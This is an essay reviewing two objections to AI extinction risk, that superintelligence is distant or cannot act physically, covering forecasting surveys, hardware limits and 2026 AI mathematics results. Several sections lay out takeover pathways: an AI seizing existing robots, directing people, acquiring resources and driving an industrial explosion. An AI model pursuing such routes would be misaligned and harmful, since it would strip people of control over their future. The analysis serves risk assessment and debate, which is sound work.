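# Objections that superintelligence is far off or cannot act on the physical world

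## What the two objections say

Some researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or could leave people permanently without control over their own future. The argument usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many critics reply that an AI would have no reason to do harm. Others raise two objections that don't depend on the AI's motives. The distance objection is that superintelligence is impossible, or too far off to deserve concern now. The physical objection is that intelligence alone cannot produce large effects in the physical world, or can do so only slowly.

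Both objections are old, and both came back in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction through AI in the next ten years above 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had hardly questioned where such claims come from. Cal Newport went further, writing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI.

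The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more general case in an open letter, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes and disputes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that extends from animals through people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, which supports the objection that superintelligence is far off. He also argues that such a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, which supports the objection that it cannot act on the physical world.

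### Impossible, far off, or slow to arrive

The strongest version of the distance objection is that nobody will ever build superintelligence. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out one argument for this before disputing it. The argument is that intelligence covers learning, reasoning, language, creativity and more, and these abilities may not add up to one quantity. If they don't, "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning, no matter how many separate tasks a machine does better. The definition of superintelligence given above counts tasks, so it does not need a single scale. A critic who accepts that definition has to argue that machines will stay behind the best people, or close to them, on a good share of the tasks.

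Another argument for impossibility is that intelligence requires a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes an "embodiment constraint", the idea that physical limits, metabolic cost and the coupling of sense and movement are part of what intelligence is. It distinguishes the well-supported finding that human concepts grow out of bodily experience from the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent, which it says goes beyond the evidence. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) rejects the stronger claim outright. This dispute is about how intelligent an AI without a body can become. The claim that such an AI cannot *act* on the physical world is a separate objection, which a critic can hold however intelligent the AI is.

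Newport's claim is only about two companies, though it sounds like a claim that superintelligence is impossible. It could be true even if another group later succeeds with other methods.

A more moderate critic says that superintelligence is possible but a long way off. This is a dispute over timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually stated as a probability by a date, such as "50 per cent by 2045". Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, and is less advanced than superintelligence. Someone may expect AGI in five years and superintelligence in fifty, and two forecasters who seem to disagree about dates may only be using different definitions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in the survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), reports that critics often put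 superintelligence hundreds or even thousands of years away. A longer survey with the same title, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), collects related arguments, including the comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the complaint that no clear path leads from current systems to AGI.

In the mildest version, AI will reach these levels, perhaps soon, but gradually. Writers on AI call the passage from AGI to superintelligence a takeoff, "hard" if it is very quick and "soft" if it takes years. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, expects massively superhuman intelligence to come through an evolutionary process of social, physical and intellectual change, and such changes take time. A soft takeoff need not be long by ordinary standards, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention ten or twenty years.

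### No body, no resources, or too slow

AGI and superintelligence are both defined by cognitive tasks. Neither definition requires an actuator, which is a device that turns a signal into physical movement, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm. A system could therefore meet either definition without ever moving anything.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything a person working remotely can, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it can work by itself for days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials, and give directions to people. Amodei adds that the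 response time of the physical world may limit it.

A system that meets every line of that description can send any instruction that a very gifted remote worker could send. But the description covers only work done at a computer, so it doesn't settle whether there is a robot to receive the instruction, whether people will follow it, whether anyone will pay for the materials, or how long the result will take.

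In its simplest form, the physical objection is that AI has no body and so cannot hurt anyone. Amodei calls this the "best possible counterargument" to his own claim that a powerful AI, if it chose to, would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world. He replies that the AI could take control of robots that already exist, such as self-driving cars, and speed up research on new ones. He adds that it may not need robots, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

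Acting through machines takes more than sending a signal to a motor. *Physical AI* (2026) defines a physical agent as a fairly autonomous system that senses physical conditions, acts through its own embodiment, and uses feedback from the effects to adjust what it does next. Mechanics constrains every step of that loop. A robot arm cannot jump to an arbitrary position, and an aircraft can change its speed only as its dynamics allow. Heat is another constraint. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled several real robots without demonstrations to copy, but that on one of them an overheating torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

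A subtler version of the physical objection accepts that an AI could control machines but denies that it would have the means to use them on a large scale. On this view, intelligence isn't power. Generals and company directors have more influence than cleverer people because they have money, authority and the cooperation of others. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued along these lines. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also separate intelligence from power, though they take the risk seriously. They treat a system's effective power as depending on its cognitive abilities, its autonomy, its access to resources, the authority people delegate to it, its coordination with other systems and people, and the institutions and controls around it. They don't claim that anyone can measure effective power, but they use the concept to show how little we can infer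 about the other factors from a high score on a reasoning test.

The remaining version is about speed. On this view, an AI could acquire bodies and resources, but the physical world would limit how fast it could get things done. The slowest necessary step in a process, its bottleneck, limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. If a project takes two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for tests, infinitely fast thought would shorten it only from ten years to eight. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is an objection of this type. So is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that the slow part is diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and daily life.

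### From capable AI to large physical effects

Several critics have noted that the argument for catastrophe has many steps. Maciej Cegłowski began a sceptical talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), by listing the premises it needs. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes doomsday scenarios as a long series of if-then steps, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". Seven of the steps concern how far off superintelligence is and whether it could act on the physical world. For each of these, some findings would rule the step out, while others would only show that it would take longer.

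| Step | What has to happen | What would close it | What would only delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI matches and then greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Some necessary ability is beyond any machine | Today's methods lack the ability, and researchers have to find new ones |
| Self-acceleration | AI helps to build more capable AI, which helps to build the next (recursive self-improvement) | Each gain makes the next so much harder that the process dies out | Scarce computing power holds back the loop |
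| Experiment | AI learns what it needs to know about the physical world | No affordable amount of testing would yield the knowledge | Cells, materials and machines take a fixed time to test |
| People and networks | People, money and connected machines carry out what the AI decides | AI never receives the access it needs and cannot take it | Checks and approvals hold up each action |
| Robot control | AI runs machines that sense and move reliably outside the laboratory | Software can never supply the necessary dexterity | Better data and hardware take years to produce |
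| Industrial growth | Machines build more machines without human labour, and output compounds (an industrial explosion) | Some essential input always needs human hands or runs out | The stock of machines has a long doubling time, the time it takes to double |
| Adoption | Firms, governments and households hand real work and authority to AI | They refuse permanently | Law, liability and habit slow them down |

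These steps do not form a single chain in which each depends on the one before. If they did, Shermer's remark would be right. Seven necessary and independent steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, chance of all succeeding. Every route requires ability first. Self-acceleration only makes ability arrive sooner, since human researchers can go on improving AI without it. If self-acceleration is strong enough that progress keeps speeding up, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. An AI could act through either people or robots. New experiments matter if the AI needs a technology that does not yet exist, but much less if existing technology is enough. An AI that must eventually manage without human workers needs industrial growth, but a cyberattack or a weapon would not require it.

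Alternative routes raise the overall probability. If two independent routes each have a 40 per cent chance of being open, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is open. These figures are only illustrations, and real steps are not independent: a more capable AI would find several of them easier at once, and a shortage of computing power would slow several. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that every step in a pathway to catastrophe needs its own argument, so evidence of great cognitive ability does not establish the other steps. They also conclude that anyone who rules out one pathway still has to examine the others before drawing conclusions about the overall risk.

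To break the chain with the distance objection alone, a critic has to show that AI will not reach the level of ability that the later steps require. That level may be below superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that systems of roughly human intelligence could threaten humanity. If they are right, the danger would remain even if superintelligence were proved impossible. To break the chain with the physical objection alone, a critic has to show that AI can act neither through people and networks nor through robots, or that neither route can ever lead to large-scale effects.

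### Delay and prevention

An objection that delays a forecast by ten years can sound like one that rules out the outcome altogether. "AI cannot run a factory" may mean that no AI ever will, or that none will before 2040. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are unusually clear about which they mean. Their "technical plateau", the outcome in which the science proves too hard for anyone to build dangerous AI, has to hold over a few thousand years. Moving a forecast from 2030 to 2040 is not a plateau in this sense, because every later step can still happen on the new schedule.

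Delay can still matter a great deal, because people can use the time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formally sets out an argument that relies on this. A threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one. Humans would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, develop a fully automated economy, grant it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down once it became a threat. On this argument, delay gives people longer to decide what to do, but the outcome still depends on what they decide.

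Yampolskiy's survey sorts objections partly along the same line, using six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. "Too Far", soft takeoff and the lack of an obvious path to AGI come under priorities, as reasons to work on something else first. "Superintelligence is Impossible", "Self-Improvement is Impossible" and "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" come under technical issues, as reasons why the danger could not arise. The distance objection therefore falls into two categories, depending on its strength. The resource and speed versions of the physical objection have no heading. The nearest entry, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, is in a list that Yampolskiy leaves for future work. The 2023 survey drops the six categories and groups objections by their supposed type of mistake, beginning with a "Crux of Time Illusion".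 The labels in both surveys reflect their position that AI risk should be taken seriously.

The philosopher Dan Williams, writing from the sceptical side, draws the line more sharply. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this feedback will speed progress up dramatically. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. The first two claims match the first two steps in the table. The third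 covers the other five steps, and it is the claim to which the physical objection applies.

Williams points out that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone can believe that AI will increasingly improve AI but doubt that this will happen quickly, or expect machines to outdo people at most things but doubt that they will do so evenly. Williams is broadly sympathetic to such doubts, but he holds that the strongest sceptical arguments bear only on speed and scale. In his view, they show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and transformation more gradual than the claims' proponents expect. To deny the direction as well, a critic would need a different kind of argument, such as that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce even in principle, and Williams does not count that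 as responsible scepticism.

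## Whether today's methods lack something essential

Critics who doubt that AI will become capable enough for the later steps tend to give one of four reasons. Some hold that today's methods lack a necessary ingredient. Others deny that intelligence is a single scale that can keep rising, point out that nobody can say how to build a smarter machine, or expect computing hardware to run into physical limits. Recent versions of these arguments are mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn first by predicting text and then by practising tasks. If the critics are right, such models should have been unable to do certain things in 2026.

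### The mathematics of 2026

The hardest test came from mathematics. In May an OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. In October it released hundreds of results in a single day. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

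On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives its simplest form in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the real count of primes up to n never differs from the count this would produce by much more than the square root of n.

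The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to understand the proof to know that it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matches Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages verified the proof.

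Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP≠VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science. The conjecture is that circuits of additions and multiplications that compute the permanent, a quantity defined for an n-by-n table of numbers, must grow faster than every power of n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved a higher lower bound than OpenAI. The day after that, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a neural network. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The proof puts it at exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4,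 OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

### A missing ingredient

Cal Newport, who denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligence, writes that nobody knows how to create such machines. He says that "many, many key technical innovations" are still needed, though he doesn't name them, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough.

Some critics name specific things they think today's methods lack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that a system trained on text lacks a world model, meaning an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict what its actions will do. A second proposed gap is continual learning. A new employee gets better at a job over weeks, whereas a language model's training ends before it starts work and uses far more examples than a person needs. On this view, a large stock of skills acquired inefficiently does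 not make up for being unable to learn new ones quickly. The third proposed gap is robust reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, says that the technology is unreliable and that this has been obvious from the start.

The reasoning version of the objection implies fairly clearly that if a model occasionally makes mistakes it cannot notice, its longer arguments are more likely to fail. A model that got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete a thousand independent steps without error only about 37 per cent of the time, and ten thousand steps almost never. An argument that fills 17 million lines of code should therefore have had almost no chance of being correct.

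In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it is little evidence of general intelligence. Claude had help from Lean, an old-fashioned symbolic program rather than a neural network, which caught the errors, and from Mathlib, which supplied more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that didn't carry over to much else.

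Newport is right about Lean, but it is less clear how much this helps the missing-ingredient argument. A proof checker rejects bad steps but does not suggest good ones, which had to come from Claude or Alpöge. And if engineers can fix a language model's unreliability by connecting it to a checker, then unreliability was a defect of the model working by itself. The objection that superintelligence is far off needs a defect that no such addition can fix. Newport correctly stresses that AI is not the same thing as language models, and mentions the systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars. This weakens his claim, because nothing stops Anthropic or OpenAI from combining a language model with something else. The Deep Blue comparison also fits Lean better than it fits Claude, since Deep Blue only played chess, whereas people use Claude to write software and letters.

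Marcus also thinks current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. Alpöge's statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this view. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy setting", and he steered the work towards a setting where they might work again. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, how long a certain chain of constructions should be, and Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". So a gifted human contributed a great deal to this proof, but the October results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance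 with OpenAI's release, in which most results came from a single prompt.

Marcus and the people most alarmed by the proof agree that today's methods work best where results can be tested. Marcus says that methods built on verification have helped mathematics more than other fields, as he predicted in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". The two disagree about how much of the world can be tested. Yudkowsky thinks the work of improving AI can be, a claim that belongs to the next step, self-acceleration.

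The year's results barely change the case for the other two candidates. The goal of a proof is fixed from the start, so proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't require the kind of learning on the job that a lawyer or a nurse does in the first year, when much of the work is finding out what the job involves. The proof is also weak evidence about whether a model can predict what will happen when somebody pushes a glass off a table. A model can keep notes and build up a library of its own results, as the Riemann project did on an enormous scale. Critics and supporters would need a different experiment to settle whether that is learning or only record-keeping. They could, for example, leave a model in an unfamiliar job for several months and compare its progress with a new recruit's.

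The other gap is open-ended judgement. Kai Williams suggests that we may live in a world where AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles "to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". There is some evidence for this in one of the October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. The part of the paper that a computer can check had a Lean certificate, but the writing showed little sense of what a reader needs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) quotes text messages from Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for most of her career. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and its citations were often irrelevant.

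The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof has to give people understanding, so an AI's argument that nobody can understand is not a proof. That may be a good account of what mathematicians value, but it has little bearing on the objection that superintelligence is far off, which is about what machines can do. A machine that breaks a code or designs a working drug has done so even if nobody understands how.

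Critics who make these objections risk moving the test each time a machine passes it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each result by saying that no one ever doubted it and naming the next thing AI cannot do. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved the great prize problems. His complaint applies to Newport's version of the objection, because a critic who doesn't name the missing innovations can always say they are still missing. It doesn't apply to the objection that AI lacks continual learning, which critics raised in advance and which no mathematical result could have tested.

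### Intelligence as many things

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues, like Pinker, that intelligence is not a single quantity, so squirrels, calculators and people can't be ranked on one scale. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly also cites the engineering rule that nothing can be best in every respect at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task. He doubts that any dimension of intelligence is infinite, since no other physical quantity is, and asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the maximum. He expects strange and useful "extra-human" minds instead of superhuman ones.

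François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a related case the same year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method does better than chance across all possible problems. He argued that general intelligence therefore does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

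Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. The theorem covers all possible problems, including those from worlds where the past gives no clue to the future, and we don't live in such a world. His illustration is a series of coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73, and it does well with exactly one kind of coin. A second uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

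$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about two thirds. Its estimate will approach the coin's bias, whatever that is, after some early mistakes. A person is more general still. On the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads and keeps making mistakes, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip. None of the three is best in every imaginable world, but we can clearly rank them by generality in the worlds we are likely to meet. That seems to me the right answer to the theorem, because nobody needs a machine that does well in worlds without order.

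Chollet's second argument doesn't rest on the theorem. According to a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that our environment is what holds us back. The Riemann proof partly supports him, since it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. But Claude had as much access to that work as any mathematician. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games.

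Scott Alexander answers Kelly by comparing intelligence with strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that it makes sense to call Einstein more intelligent than a toddler, because Einstein was better at practically every mental task, even if it may be silly to ask whether the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. Superintelligence is defined by tasks, so it needs only a comparison like the one between Einstein and the toddler.

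The results of 2026 count against two of Kelly's claims. If people were at the top of the mathematical dimension, the Riemann hypothesis would not have stood for 167 years and then been resolved by a mathematician working with a machine. The machine was also a general model with a checker attached, whereas Kelly's rule about trade-offs suggests it would be a specialist. Kelly's claim that machine minds will be alien has held up better. Moshkovitz called the construction at the centre of the Unique Games proof "some alien craziness".

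His central claim, that no single system will outdo people at everything, is still open, and results in mathematics alone cannot settle it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that also rejects the linear scale, explains why. If a system's strengths and weaknesses combine in unfamiliar ways, it may fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence, so a botched wedding plan is no reason to dismiss the Riemann proof. Excellent work on one kind of task also doesn't guarantee breadth, so the proof can't be used to predict how well the system would plan a wedding.

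### No recipe for a smarter machine

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, makes an argument that does not depend on what intelligence is. Her colleague Olle Häggström (2026) transcribes it from a video in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She says that predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 assume that machines will soon build machines smarter than themselves. Nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this, she argues, because nobody knows how to build something smarter than us. "If they did, they would have done that already," she says. She concludes that the predictions are baseless and that there is no rational ground for concern.

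Häggström replies that this argument would rule out concern about any future technology, because it relies on nothing specific to AI except that the technology doesn't exist yet. It would also rule out forecasts of economic growth, which comes mainly from inventions that nobody has made yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hattiangadi's standard implies that Rutherford was justified in dismissing the idea, and that Einstein and Szilard had no rational basis for the letter they sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn of atomic weapons.

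This succeeds as an answer to the argument she actually gives, but the examples are not equally good. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium and understood in outline how a chain reaction would work, so a defender of Hattiangadi could say that the letter had the beginnings of a recipe and that forecasts of superintelligence have none. The 1933 example avoids that reply, but it shows only that Rutherford was wrong to rule atomic power out, not that anyone in 1933 had good grounds to expect a bomb within twelve years. Häggström's best example is the economists, who forecast growth from its past course without naming a single invention. A forecast of AI can rest on trends in the same way, but his reply leaves open whether those trends justify a date as near as 2030.

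Häggström also notices that her conclusion could mean either that the probability of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is negligible, or that we should ignore the possibility however probable it is. Not knowing how such an AI would work supports neither claim. It is a reason to be unsure when the AI will arrive, but not to be confident that it won't. On the second claim, Häggström points out that trial and error has served people well because others could learn from a failed aeroplane, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

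Another weakness in Hattiangadi's argument is its assumption that a builder must be able to list the operations in advance. In machine learning, engineers choose a training procedure and a measure of success, and training finds the operations. In October 2026 nobody could have listed the steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By her reasoning, it was pure speculation that a machine would soon help to find one, yet a proof existed by the middle of November. A defender can fairly reply that there is an exact test for a proof but not for "smarter than us". That reply repeats the point about testability and doesn't show that builders must know the operations in advance.

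### The limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He requires AGI to do physical work, which the definition used here does not, so he is claiming less than his title suggests. His argument about computing does not depend on this requirement. A chip has to calculate and to move data to where the calculation happens. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for calculation, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. By his account, GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018. The gains since then came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and storing each number in 16 bits,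 then 8, then 4.

Dettmers combines this with a rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. If every equal step forward doubles the computing required, ten steps need about a thousand times as much. While hardware improved exponentially, the two trends cancelled out and the cost stayed manageable. Without that improvement the cost grows exponentially, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". In 2017 Kelly reported a similar claim from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who told him that each added level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms.

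Dettmers applies the same rule to ideas. He writes that new ideas in a mature field are so similar to old ones that they bring only small refinements, and that a superintelligence would fill gaps in what we can do without extending the frontier. The mathematics of 2026 counts against this part of the argument. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as descended from an argument by Stepanov, which had settled an easier version of the problem. In Dettmers' terms, the proof is therefore a refinement in one of the most crowded fields, yet it solved that field's most famous problem.

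The claim about chips is harder to judge from these results. A proof doesn't show how much computing it took to find, and a single year of progress could happen even if scaling has one or two years left. The new exponent for matrix multiplication won't ease the limits on chips soon. It describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, and fast methods of this kind usually carry so much overhead that they are slower than ordinary ones at practical sizes. The proof also shows that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4, which adds a mathematical limit to the physical ones.

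Even if Dettmers is right about the chips, he would still have to show that the best system anyone can build within the hardware limit falls short of the best humans, and he gives no estimate of that. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests there is room for more ability within the limit. Dettmers replies that brains are at a physical boundary too, because a mother could not feed a fetus with a larger one, but that limit comes from pregnancy and does not apply to a data centre. He also says that small companies have come close to the best models with far fewer resources, and that better software might rival scale. If so, ability may keep rising for some time after the chips stop improving.

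## When forecasters expect it, and how past forecasts did

A critic who calls superintelligence far off, but not impossible, needs a forecast, usually from a survey of AI researchers. The latest large survey badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, asked more than a thousand researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, the same month OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

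An error of nearly thirty years does not prove that researchers' timelines are much too long, because a median is not a prediction that something will happen in a particular year.

### What a median leaves out

A forecaster's timeline spreads probability over many years. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, so a forecaster with a median of 2054 may still think there is a fair chance that it happens by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, publishes enough detail to show how wide the spread can be. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

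| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median is January 2030, but he gives a one in ten chance to a date after October 2070. His median is only about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but their 90 per cent dates are forty years apart. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a delay caused by government restrictions would not prove them wrong.

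A survey median also hides how much the respondents disagree. AI Impacts asks each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst must then use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to merge the curves. In Adamczewski's suggested summary of the 2023 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' answers for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, so critics and alarmists could each find hundreds of researchers in the survey who agree with them.

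### Two questions, 69 years apart

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the respondents' knowledge of AI does. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They asked the rest when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median of the 774 answers was 2116, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

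The two questions should have produced nearly the same date. Both include physical work, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that an occupation can count as one complicated task, so machines that do every task better also do every occupation better. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from optimists mostly getting one version. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something short and well defined, while people who read "occupation" think of a nurse's whole working week. Whatever the reason, a critic who cites 2116 has to explain why 2047 should be discounted, and someone who cites 2047 to raise the alarm has to do the same for 2116.

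In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts defends its sample. It invited about 20,000 researchers, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and about 15 per cent took part. But knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting what other people's networks will do in twenty years. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think that the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

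### Always twenty years away

Sceptics often say that AGI has always been predicted to be twenty years away. There is some evidence for this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of past predictions, which found that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the prediction. The review adds that the data for this analysis were limited.

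AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical across surveys, which allows a better test. The median date for machines that do every task better was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, as Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023). The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. If the predicted date had moved back a year for every year that passed, the wait would have stayed the same. Most of the fall came in a single year, soon after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that researchers respond to visible progress but hadn't expected it.

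An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported similar dates, with a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Its definition was less demanding than AI Impacts's, since it asked only for machines that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. More than ten years later, many experts still name the middle of the century. The forecast date has stayed about the same while the time remaining has shrunk, contrary to the sceptics' remark. The date may also have stayed the same because people with no clear idea choose 2050 as a round number.

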